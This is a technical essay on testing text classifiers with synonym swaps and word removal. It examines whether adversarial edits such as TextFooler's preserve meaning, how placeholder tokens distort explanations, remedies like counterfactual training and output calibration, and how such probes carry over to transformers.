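The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, and both suggest that counter-fitted vectors preserve meaning better than BERT's suggestions do. But the attacks preserve the label far more often than the meaning. People labelled 89% of unaltered reviews correctly and 86% of those altered by TextFooler, even though only about a quarter of TextFooler's swaps kept the meaning. A review usually gives several clues to the writer's opinion, and one badly chosen word may leave the others intact. Dyrmishi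 and colleagues also found that changing more words damaged the meaning but had no detectable effect on how often people chose the correct label.

Earlier results looked better largely because they measured agreement on labels rather than on meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reported that people's labels for original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% of the time for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Those figures are close to the 86% in the later survey.

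Hauser and colleagues estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. The figure is so high because an attack usually changes several words, and they require every swap to be valid. If 24% of swaps keep the meaning and the swaps are independent, every swap is valid in about 6% of sentences with two swaps and only 0.3% of those with four. Wei and colleagues' algorithm makes four synonym swaps in an average ten-word title. Its candidate synonyms may be better or worse than TextFooler's, but someone testing the response to a synonym should change one word at a time and use heavier edits only to map the model's behavior more broadly.

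Randomly chosen swaps may preserve the meaning and label more often than these studies suggest. An attack keeps the swaps that change the classifier's answer, and those swaps are more likely to change the meaning too. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), people's sentiment labels stayed the same after a synonym swap for 85% of original texts, compared with 71% of texts that a program had first altered to make the classifier vulnerable to the swap.

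### Can filters remove the bad swaps?

Requiring a minimum similarity between word vectors removes antonyms and unrelated words well, but is poor at removing synonyms for the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity in the counter-fitted vectors separates suitable synonyms from other words, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense. It was 0.43 for other forms of the same word, so a stricter minimum tends to favour another form, such as "recommends", over a synonym, such as "commend".

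Part-of-speech filters stop a verb from replacing a noun, but they don't ensure that a synonym has the right sense. Duncan and colleagues point out that "sentence" can mean "phrase" or "judgment", both nouns, and that "judgment" is more likely to suit a crime novel. They therefore used a part-of-speech filter and also required a minimum similarity between the original word and its synonym, measured with word vectors trained on each author's own novels. The results are mostly readable, but "closely" was replaced with "intimately" in a description of mothers who "clutched their children closely".

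Comparing whole sentences doesn't solve the problem either. Chiang and Lee found that a widely used sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a single vector, gave similar scores whether words were replaced with synonyms or antonyms. Even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or more, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. Grammar checkers also miss many errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, a popular checker found an average of only 0.97 errors.

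Very strict similarity limits help preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose a minimum similarity of 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. On three sets of reviews, average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, while TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–93% to 5–14%. Most of its earlier successes therefore relied on swaps that the new limits reject. Some of those swaps may have been acceptable, since Hauser and colleagues found that people approved of many swaps below these limits.

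The remaining failures are more convincing. In a review that began "Skip the film and buy", changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's answer from negative to positive. No reader would judge the review differently because of that plural, so this is clearly a fault.

### "Exercise" and "sports"

Wei and colleagues give a similar example. Their news classifier assigned the title "exercise helps her age swimmingly" to health with a probability of 98.9%. When they replaced "exercise" with "sports", it chose sport with a probability of 92.7%. They say the two titles mean nearly the same thing.

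"Exercise" and "sports" are close in meaning, but exercise includes walking and physiotherapy, while sports suggests games and competition. With "swimmingly" in the title, an editor could reasonably expect a story about an older swimmer and file it under sport, so some shift towards sport is sensible. But the title still describes something that helps a person age well, and the classifier now gives health a probability of 7.3% at most, so it seems to rely too much on one word.

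A few readers could help settle the question by labelling the new title without seeing the original or the classifier's answer. If most chose health, the classifier's label would be clearly wrong. If they split between health and sport, the problem would be the classifier's confidence rather than its label. Wei and colleagues do not report such a check.

The same uncertainty affects Wei and colleagues' larger experiment, in which they replaced the most influential word in each test sentence with one of its neighbours in the GloVe word vectors. This changed the news classifier's label in 17% of cases and the comment classifier's in 6%. Replacing two words raised the figures to 22% and 11%. They count these changes as errors, but some of the new labels may be correct. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people mislabelled altered reviews 17 percentage points more often than originals,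 so the news classifier's 17% rate isn't strong evidence of faults until someone has checked the labels.

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 swaps and the classifier changes its answer on 170 of them. If readers agree with the new answer in 60 cases and prefer the old one in the other 110, then 11% of the swaps exposed a fault. The developer should also check a sample of the 830 unchanged answers, because the classifier is wrong if it keeps its answer when a swap changes the correct label.

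### Which words does the classifier treat alike?

Wei and colleagues found "exercise" and "sports" by comparing the distance between each word pair's GloVe vectors with the distance between the pair's transition matrices in the map. In an "adversarial pair", the vectors are close but the matrices are not. A "collaborative pair" is the reverse.

| Topic | Adversarial pair | Collaborative pair |
|---|---|---|
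| Sport | cup, cups | lakers, wozniacki |
| World | yemen, usa | yemen, gaddafi |
| US | wildfire, tsunami | wildfire, texas |
| Business | wall, behind | wall, mortgage |
| Health | exercise, sports | therapy, rice |
| Science and technology | windows, open | climate, software |

Few of the adversarial pairs are synonyms, although Wei and colleagues call them that. "Yemen" and "usa" are different countries, and a classifier with separate labels for US and world news should treat them differently. "Windows" and "open" may be neighbours because people open windows, but in technology news "Windows" usually means the software. Some of the collaborative pairs also reflect sensible behaviour, since the Lakers play basketball and Caroline Wozniacki played tennis, so both names point to sport.

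The definitions also overlap. For the examples in the table, a collaborative pair has a map distance of at most 0.012 and a GloVe distance of at least 0.1. An adversarial pair has a map distance of at least 0.01 and a GloVe distance of at most 0.2. A pair with a map distance of 0.011 and a GloVe distance of 0.15 would fit both definitions. Rare words may also look more alike than they are, because most rows of their matrices are guesses that give a high probability of staying in the same state.

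Adversarial pairs make stronger attacks. When Wei and colleagues used them to choose one replacement per sentence, they misled the news classifier in 34% of cases with a tight limit on GloVe distance and 44% with a looser one. They acknowledge that the looser limit lets meanings drift further, but say the correct labels stay the same. Without readers' labels, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from additional classifier faults rather than changes in meaning.

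These results also raise doubts about synonym transition, Zhang and colleagues' rule for filling a missing row by copying one from a similar word. If "exercise" had no row and "sports" were its nearest available neighbour, the copied row could push a health title towards sport. A swap that changes the label must also change the classifier's path through the sentence, and other swaps may change the path without changing the label. Similar transitions are therefore less common than the 83% of news titles that kept their label might suggest.

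However, the experiment targeted the most influential words. Many other words hardly affect the classifier, and copying a neighbour's row may be fairly safe for them. This could explain why the rule improved agreement so much overall even though it was unreliable for words that decide the topic.

### How sensitive are newer models?

Large language models also change their answers when synonyms replace familiar words. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had one language model rewrite test questions with synonyms and gave both versions to 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, accuracy fell by an average of 7.72 percentage points. GPT-5-mini dropped from 80.0% to 70.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 84.9% to 76.1%. Changing the sentence structure but not the words lowered average accuracy by only 1.64 points.

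Some of this drop probably comes from damaged questions. In one example, the correct answer about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A wrong option changed from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model made these changes despite instructions to keep technical terms. A student who knew the theory might also hesitate, and Kostić and colleagues do not report how people scored on the new questions. On a reading test where the rewriting left the answer unchanged in the passage, the models' average score fell by only 3.38 points, although the tasks differ in other ways.

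Larger models tended to lose more accuracy on MMLU, but they aren't necessarily more fragile, because the smallest had little accuracy to lose. A Llama model with one billion parameters started at 25.7%, about what guessing would achieve with four options, and lost only 0.9 points. All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

Choosing synonyms more carefully or replacing fewer words has less effect. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) found that replacing medical terms with clinically accurate synonyms often had little effect on accuracy. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) tested classifiers that sort research papers by type. Replacing 30% of eligible terms with synonyms had a limited effect on these classifiers, but replacing 50% or 100% caused larger losses.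 *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) also reports that accuracy falls gradually as synonyms replace more words, and more sharply after paraphrasing. The 40% replacement rate that Wei and colleagues use lies between the 30% and 50% levels in the biomedical study.

*Brittlebench* (2026) tests a wider range of edits to the wording and form of questions, and finds that commercial models lose about as much accuracy as openly available ones. But accuracy can hide many changed answers. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes a test that swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there". Each model's overall accuracy hardly moved, yet about fifty of its answers changed. If 25 correct answers become wrong and 25 wrong ones become correct, the score stays the same, so a developer has to compare individual answers to find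 the changes.

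## When do altered sentences stop telling us about the model in use?

Swapping in a synonym can preserve a sentence's meaning and correct label but produce text unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier still returns probabilities for this out-of-distribution input, but the training data did not determine what they should be, so they depend partly on arbitrary factors such as the network's initial weights.

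Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show the problem in a simple case. A developer trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then asks how much a word mattered to the classifier's answer. The usual method is to remove the word, often by replacing it with BERT's mask token, and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Since each input has only one word, every altered input is the same single mask token. The dictionary has no entry for the mask token, so the classifier never learned a label for it.

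Suppose the classifier gives "superb" a 95% chance of being positive and gives the lone mask token 50%, so the measured importance of "superb" is 45 percentage points. The developer then trains another copy on the same dictionary with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. This copy also gives "superb" 95% but gives the mask token 90%. The measured importance of "superb" drops to 5 points, although both copies learned the same thing about the word.

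BERT's earlier training gave the mask token a useful vector, so the outcome here isn't entirely due to chance. The token lacks only a learned connection to a sentiment label. The news classifier's unknown-word token may have had less training.

### Did the news classifier ever read the token?

This is unclear from the published account. Wei and colleagues introduce the token only when they make the altered sentences, and do not explain how their networks handled unknown words in training.

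The size of the vocabulary suggests that the networks were trained without the unknown-word token. Developers often train this token by substituting it for the rarest words in the training set. But the news vocabulary of 20,317 words seems to include every distinct word in the dataset, which would leave none for the token to replace. The network still labelled test titles that almost certainly contain names missing from the training titles. It may have skipped those names or read them all as one placeholder, perhaps this token.

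Anyone with the trained network could find out by comparing the token's vector before and after training. A word's vector normally changes only when the word appears in a training example, so an identical vector would mean that training never touched the token. (Some training methods also shrink every vector slightly, which is easy to recognise.)

An untrained token may have little effect on the output. The training data also contained many rare words whose vectors may have barely changed, and the network may have learned to keep its output nearly the same when they appear, in which case the token could behave like any other rare word. But the token's random vector could also happen to resemble those of words that the network associates with sport, and training would not have corrected this.

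The token affects more than its own transition matrix, because a recurrent network processes each later word from a hidden state that the token has already changed. With tokens in 12% of positions in ten-word titles, about 35% of all transitions come from real words that follow at least one token, and the token's own transitions bring the total to 47%. The map counts a transition for "movie" after two tokens the same way as one from an ordinary review, so an arbitrary response to the token can also distort the rows of familiar words.

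### A confounded test or a plain fact?

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) argues that removing part of an input both takes information away from the model and gives it an unfamiliar kind of input. If the model's accuracy falls, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Hooker and colleagues' evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard image network classified 76.68% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of each photograph held enough information for most of the original accuracy, so the missing information need not have lowered accuracy by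 more than about 13 of the 76 points that the first network lost.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that a developer should retrain the model on altered inputs before measuring how much the removed parts mattered. They call this test ROAR, for "remove and retrain", and acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the developer set out to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's scores.

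Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, there is no need to separate the effect of replacing words from the effect of the input being unfamiliar. The developer replaced some words, and that changed this model's prediction. For the altered input to have been familiar, the model would have needed different training data, which would have made it a different model.

One of Hooker and colleagues' examples supports this reply, although they use it to argue for retraining. They fitted a linear model to artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information about the label. When they removed the 12 uninformative inputs first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. They treat the early fall as a false alarm. But all 16 inputs contained noise from a shared source, so the original model could use the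 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The early fall correctly showed that the model relied on the 12 inputs, even though they carried no information about the label on their own.

Hase and colleagues still object to unfamiliar inputs because people misread the results. Someone who hears that a word was "important" expects this to reflect what the model learned from its data. If the score depends heavily on the random seed, it is true of the model but doesn't mean what the listener thinks it means. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", borrowing the term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

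The news classifier's response to the unknown-word token matters if the classifier encodes new names as that token, but the response is poor evidence that the classifier had learned to rely on the word the token replaced.

Wei and colleagues say that the token helps the map generalise to words outside the original dataset. This holds only if the classifier replaces such words with the token. If it skips them, the token's matrix describes something that never happens in use.

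### Five ways to remove a word

How unfamiliar an altered input is depends partly on what replaces the missing words. Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They trained ten copies of each, with different random seeds, on each of two tasks. One task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), and the other was to decide how two sentences are logically related (SNLI). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in the test sentences in each of these ways:

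- replacing the tokens with the mask token
- leaving the text unchanged but setting the model's attention mask so that it ignores those positions
- deleting the tokens, which shortens the sentence
- replacing their vectors with zeros
- filling the gaps with words that a language model suggests, and averaging the predictions over the possible fillings

All five methods removed the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues treated a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of a less familiar input. The mask token and the attention mask lowered accuracy the least. Accuracy with the better of these two was higher than with the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT on sentence pairs and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with the mask token.

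Filling the gaps with suggested words regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural text. Accuracy may be misleading here, because a suggested word can reverse a review's meaning. A changed answer would then be correct, and the lower accuracy would not show that the input was unfamiliar to the classifier.

The number of removed words also makes a large difference. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted words from the inputs of BERT classifiers for three tasks. Deleting one word lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, and deleting about half of the words lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7 points. Without retraining, we can't say how much of the larger fall came from lost information and how much from the inputs being unlike the training data. But the smaller fall limits how large the two effects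 together can be, so unfamiliar inputs are much less of a problem for a probe that changes a single word.

Neither study tested a recurrent network or an untrained token, so the good results for the mask token may not hold for the news classifier.

### Can a language model spot the strange sentences?

Measuring how improbable a text is gives a more direct way to find unfamiliar inputs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) does this with two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model from Google. One version had general training in following instructions, and the other had extra training on the classification task.

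For each version, they calculated the negative log-likelihood of 200 original film reviews, a score that is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. They counted an altered review as out of distribution if it scored above a threshold that 99% of the originals stayed below. The edits replaced 10% to 50% of the words in each review, starting with the ones that mattered most to the model's answer. Three methods of ranking the words gave somewhat different results, so the table shows ranges.

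| What replaced the words | Flagged by the instruction-tuned model | Flagged by the task-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Nothing (attention set to zero) | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Nothing (words deleted) | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Words written by another language model | 1.3–10.9% | 0.4–2.0% |

For the instruction-tuned model, almost every review with unknown-word tokens was stranger than nearly all of the originals. The results for deletion vary widely depending on which words are removed. Deleting the words chosen by one ranking method left 80% of reviews below the threshold, while deleting those chosen by another left fewer than 20% below it.

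Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the task-trained model's low figures as a sign that it copes well with damaged text, but the figures may instead mean that its likelihoods no longer detect unusual text reliably. The threshold was set so that about 1% of untouched reviews exceed it, yet reviews full of mask tokens exceeded it even less often. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also cite earlier work in which task training weakened the general knowledge of language that this kind of test needs. A low figure for such a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it learned how to respond to the mask token.

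The choice of replacement also affected their main result, a ranking of methods for identifying important words. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings agreed well when different language models wrote the replacements, but poorly when the researchers used tokens, deletion or attention changes instead. A developer who used only one kind of placeholder could easily mistake its side effects for a finding about the model.

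### A shift towards one label

Unfamiliar inputs can push a model's answers in a consistent direction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes this in image classifiers, where blacking out parts of a picture skewed predictions towards unrelated classes. The black patches also made LIME explanations inconsistent and no better than random ones. The paper calls the effect missingness bias, because the patches themselves change the answer, apart from any information they hide.

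*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When the researchers blanked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier changed its answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

To measure the bias, they compare how often the model chooses each label before and after the edits. If p(c) is the share of original inputs that receive label c and q(c) is the share of altered inputs that do, the bias is

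Σ q(c) × ln(q(c) / p(c)),

where the sum runs over the labels. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the shares stay the same.

Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of comments toxic and half harmless. After a developer adds unknown-word tokens to the comments, the classifier labels 80% toxic and 20% harmless. The bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), which is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19 nats.

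Like overall accuracy, the measure misses opposite changes that cancel out. If 30 of 100 comments change from toxic to harmless and another 30 change the other way, the bias is zero.

This measure can also exaggerate bias, because it counts only the top label. If a developer replaces every word in every comment, the classifier might give each one a 51% chance of being toxic. That is reasonable for comments with no content, but "toxic" is now the top label every time, so the measured bias rises to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Applying the same formula to the average probabilities gives only 0.0002, so a developer should calculate both.

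Sridhar and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". Multiple-choice questions suit this measure because a model that loses information has no medical reason to favour one answer position over another. Fine-tuning the model on questions with about half the words replaced did not remove the bias, which still averaged 0.17 nats on MedQA and 0.15 on MedMCQA. For comparison, a shift from 50/50 to 80/20 gives a slightly larger value.

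The language model splits "UNKWORDS" into ordinary text fragments, which have trained vectors, unlike the token in the news classifier. An untrained random vector therefore can't be causing the problem. But a question with "UNKWORDS" in every other position is strange as a whole, and that may be enough to shift the answers.

### Training on the placeholder from the start

Hase and colleagues' remedy is Counterfactual Training, which trains the model on altered inputs so that they are familiar when used as tests. They double each training batch by adding a copy of every example, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

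In return, the models' accuracy on inputs with missing words was up to 22.9 points higher than that of models with standard training. The choice of placeholder also almost stopped mattering. The only significant difference left was 2.2 points, between zero vectors and the attention mask when 80% of the tokens were removed.

The training also changed which words seemed important. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Hase and colleagues used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered BERT's confidence most. Removing them lowered the standard model's confidence by an average of 55.8 points, but the retrained model's by only 31.6. Hase and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores. Some of the difference may instead reflect a real change in the model, because training with half the words missing may make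 it depend less on any one of them.

Hase and colleagues cannot guarantee that their method fully removes the influence of the random seed, and it can't help with a classifier already in use.

A developer who has not yet released the classifier could instead replace about 12% of the words in the training titles with the unknown-word token. This would give the token a trained vector, and later probes could insert the token at the same rate. It would remove far less information than deleting 50% to 95% of each title, and it would prepare the classifier for new names.

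### Using more natural replacements

Another remedy is to leave the model unchanged and make the altered text more ordinary. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained other language models to fill in the missing words, and the instruction-tuned Gemma flagged at most 10.9% of the results. But they designed these editors to change the model's answer, so many of the replacements should change the meaning too. They also warn that an editor may find shortcuts that the classifier uses, and that the method needs a lot of computation for long texts.

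Pham and colleagues object to input marginalisation for a different reason. This method hides one word, uses BERT to predict replacements, and averages the classifier's predictions over them, giving more weight to the likelier ones. The word's importance is the difference between this average and the original prediction. In one of their examples, BERT predicts the hidden word "hot" in "hot air balloons" with a probability of 0.9997. The other candidates have a combined weight of 0.0003, so they can change the average probability by at most 0.0003. The method will therefore give "hot" almost no importance, even if the classifier relies on it completely.

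Across three datasets, BERT guessed the hidden word correctly about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time. If a probe uses BERT's top suggestion, each correct guess leaves the sentence unchanged and adds no new transition. The developer could exclude the original word, but in a phrase like "hot air balloons" the alternatives are so improbable that the text becomes strange.

Pham and colleagues found no evidence that input marginalisation works better than deleting the word. They explain that an earlier study reached the opposite conclusion because its test replaced the most important words with BERT's suggestions, which favours a method that uses BERT in the same way. On film reviews, input marginalisation scored 0.492 on this test and deletion scored 0.507, where lower is better. When the test deleted words instead, deletion scored 0.424 and input marginalisation scored 0.473.

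Natural replacements did help when many words were missing. LIME normally deletes about half the words in each altered sentence. Filling those gaps with BERT's suggestions made LIME slightly but consistently better at finding words that mattered to retrained classifiers, although its choices did not match people's any better. Wei and colleagues' algorithm changes about half the words in a title, so it is closer to this case than to deleting a single word.

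Single-synonym tests may work better with words the classifier learned well in training. In the title about ageing, "sports" replaced "exercise". The news classifier had learned both words well and linked each strongly to a topic, so its response is much more likely to reflect its training than its response to an unknown-word token is.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the model and the text alone and adjust the model's answers. Their method, MCal, takes the raw scores that the model gives to the labels, written as a vector z, and replaces them with

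Wz + b,

where W is a square table of weights and b is a list of constants, one for each label. If unknown-word tokens raise the score for sport by 1.5 in every title, for example, the correction can subtract 1.5 from it. With seven labels there are 49 weights and seven constants, so the developer has only 56 numbers to fit.

To fit the corrections, the developer collects pairs of original and altered inputs, then trains each correction to make the model's answer for the altered input match its answer for the original. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. In one set of tests, every fit took five seconds or less. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each edit rate, because the bias usually depends on how much of the input is missing.

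MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did. On one set of tabular medical data, the bias was 0.10 nats without correction, about 0.006 after retraining and 0.00002 with MCal. The model in that test, XGBoost, has a built-in method for handling missing values, but using that method raised the bias to 0.21 nats.

The comparison somewhat favours MCal, because MCal used a separate correction for each edit rate, while a single retrained model had to handle them all. When MCal used one correction for all rates, it usually did worse than retraining. MCal also needs the model's raw scores, which some commercial services do not provide.

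MCal suits explanations better than probing. It treats the model's answer to the original input as the right answer for the altered one. If a synonym exposes a fault by changing the label from health to sport, the correction will push the label back toward health and may hide the fault from the developer. MCal also corrects only the outputs, so if a token changes a recurrent network's hidden state, the network still processes the next word from that altered state, even when the scores look normal.

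The correction could still help a developer diagnose the problem. If a few constants restore most of the original answers, the placeholder probably shifts the model's output in the same direction for every title. If even the full correction has little effect, the responses depend on the particular sentence, and the developer needs to examine them one by one.

### Checks a tester can run

Wei and colleagues report results for only one pair of edit rates, and a tester could learn much more by varying them. One series might change a single word per title, then 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. If the classifier keeps its label on 95% of titles after one change but only 60% at the highest rate, the results at the lower rates are easier to interpret. The higher rates may still help fill the map, but the tester should record which rows depend on them.

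Synonym replacement and word dropout also need separate runs, because only dropout uses a placeholder token. To match the original mixture, the dropout run should replace 12% of the words with the token. If the label shares shift in the dropout run but not in the synonym run, the token is the likely cause.

Running the probes on copies of the classifier trained with different seeds can also show which kind of edit produces more reproducible responses. Suppose that pairs of copies agree on 85% of the original titles, 83% of titles with synonyms and 65% of titles with tokens. The synonym responses are then nearly as reproducible as the ordinary ones, but the token responses are much less so. Hase and colleagues used ten seeds for each setting, which is practical for a small recurrent network.

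If the token never appeared in training, the tester can avoid retraining by giving the token a new random vector, drawn in the same way as the original, and running the probes again. Training never used the original vector, so the rest of the network would have turned out the same with the new one. Repeating this with twenty random vectors would show how much of the token's transition matrix is due to chance.

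A tester comparing label shares has to allow for random variation, which makes the divergence slightly positive even if the edits have no effect. If the original shares are treated as exact, this no-effect divergence averages about (k − 1)/(2n) for k labels and n independent altered sentences. With seven labels, that is 0.015 nats for 200 titles and 0.0004 for 8,000. A result of 0.01 would therefore mean little with 200 titles but would be a clear shift with 8,000.

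A language model can also score how natural the altered sentences are, with Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's 99% threshold. It should be a general model rather than one trained for the task, and it should not be the model that wrote the replacements, since that model would tend to score its own suggestions as natural. The score is most useful for synonym replacement, because almost any sentence with an unknown-word token will fail.

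It is safer to report the classifier's results separately for sentences above and below the threshold than to discard the sentences that fail, because some improbable titles, such as a health story that mentions "Gaddafi", could be real. If most of the apparent faults are above the threshold, someone should read a sample of those sentences before anyone changes the classifier.

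## Does the method carry over to transformers and large language models?

A developer can change a word and compare the labels before and after with any text classifier, including a transformer. The map is harder to carry over, because it requires an output after every word and newer models seldom use an unknown-word token. No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2022–2023 experiment on a transformer classifier. Wei and colleagues ran it only on LSTMs, and when members of the group later studied transformers, they did not use altered sentences to build their maps.

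### Where would the output trace come from?

A transformer updates each word's vector by mixing in information from other words, a step called attention. An encoder such as BERT uses the words on both sides. When it processes "hospital lockout leaves nurses unpaid", its vector for "lockout" reflects "nurses", so it never processes "hospital lockout" alone.

A developer can still get an output for each opening part of a title by running the encoder on "hospital", then on "hospital lockout", and so on. A ten-word title takes ten runs, which process 55 words in total instead of 10, but this is practical for short texts. However, the resulting trace combines outputs from separate runs, and the encoder doesn't go through this sequence when it processes the whole title. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) therefore call the transitions between such outputs a "simulation" in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*.

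In a decoder such as Llama, each word's vector depends only on that word and the words before it, so a single run gives a vector for every beginning of the text. If the developer has trained a layer to predict the label from the last word's vector, they can apply it to the earlier vectors too, although it may not have learned to classify incomplete titles. The same is true of a recurrent classifier trained only on complete titles. If the label comes from a question placed after the text, such as "Is this comment toxic?", the developer has to add the question to each beginning separately.

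A decoder also stores vectors for every earlier word and can use any of them at the next step, while a recurrent network carries forward only a hidden state of fixed size. Grouping beginnings by their label probabilities may therefore lose more information with a decoder than with a recurrent network.

### What can replace the unknown-word token?

Most transformers split text into tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words, so a rare surname becomes several familiar pieces instead of one unknown word. BERT has an unknown-word token, but uses it mainly for characters missing from its vocabulary. Inserting that token would show how the classifier responds to a strange symbol, not to a new name. Many newer models can build any text from bytes and need no such token.

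The best substitute depends on what the developer wants to learn. Suppose they replace "Djokovic" in the title "Djokovic reaches Paris final":

| Replacement | What the response shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An invented name, such as "Melkovar" | How the classifier handles a new word | The pieces may resemble real names or words |
| "Someone" | Whether the other words are enough in a readable title | The word has a meaning of its own |
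| The mask token | How the classifier handles a gap of the kind used in its early training | Most decoders have no mask token |
| The same title, with attention to the name switched off | What the other words support in their original positions | The developer needs control of the attention mask |
| Nothing (deletion) | How the classifier handles the shorter title | Later words change position, and the grammar may break |
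| A visible marker, such as "REDACTED" | How the classifier handles censored text | The marker itself may push the answer towards one label |

Invented names come closest to serving the original purpose of the unknown-word token, which was to prepare the map for words outside the dataset. A developer could insert a hundred different names and combine their transitions into one matrix for new names, so that no single spelling influences it much.

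Researchers should compare several replacements to find out how much "Djokovic" contributed to the label. If the label stays at sport after deletion and with "someone", but changes to technology with "REDACTED", the marker probably caused the change. Ordinary-looking text can also have this effect, as when "UNKWORDS" shifted Llama's answers.

Splitting words also affects synonym replacement. A word in several pieces has no single input vector in the transformer, so the developer needs another source of candidates, such as a thesaurus or separate word vectors. The transformer can process any word from that source. If a synonym has more pieces than the original, the two traces no longer line up token by token, so the developer should compare the outputs after the last piece of each word.

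### Can a recurrent network stand in for the transformer?

Zhang and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to imitate a transformer. The network learned to give the same labels as the transformer and to produce an internal vector close to the transformer's at the end of each string. They then used L*, the query-learning algorithm, to extract an automaton from the recurrent network.

The test used 16 artificial languages with small alphabets, not ordinary text. BERT learned eight of the languages perfectly, and the automata agreed with it on every test string. On four languages that BERT failed to learn, agreement was between 69% and 76%.

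On parity, a fifth unlearned language, the automaton agreed with BERT on 99.6% of the strings, a much better result than on the other four but probably a misleading one. BERT was right on 50% of the strings, and the recurrent network agreed with BERT on 50%, so a faithful copy of the recurrent network could not have matched BERT so closely. BERT and the automaton may both have given almost every string the same label.

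The automata had about 30 states for languages that were difficult for BERT, although fewer than 10 would usually be enough. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT memorised long patterns instead of learning the rule. But the extra states could also have come from the recurrent network, since the automata were built from it.

A developer could train a similar stand-in for a news classifier and cluster the stand-in's outputs, because L* would be too slow for a news vocabulary. Altered sentences would be useful training data, and the transformer would label them, so an edit that changed the meaning would not produce a wrong label. The map would describe the stand-in, not the transformer, so the developer would also need to compare the two models on altered sentences not used in training.

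### Can we convert a transformer directly?

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, start from a calculation instead of training an imitation. In a simplified decoder with one layer, each word i has a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, and the last word also supplies a query vector qₙ. Attention gives the weighted average

(Σ vᵢ × e^(qₙ·kᵢ)) / (Σ e^(qₙ·kᵢ)).

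A recurrent network can compute this average one word at a time by storing the total weight and the average so far. Suppose two words have weights of 1 and 3, and values of 0 and 1. After the first word, the total weight is 1 and the average is 0. After the second, the total weight is 4 and the average is (1 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 4 = 0.75, the same as attention gives. The paper's printed formula divides by the total weight again, which would give 0.19. Removing the extra division corrects the formula.

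A larger difficulty is that the weights depend on the last word's query, so they change when another word arrives and the network has to start again. In this simplified decoder, each word always has the same query, so the network could avoid rereading by storing a total and average for each possible last word. In a deeper transformer, the queries in later layers also depend on the preceding text, so storing one total and average per word is no longer enough.

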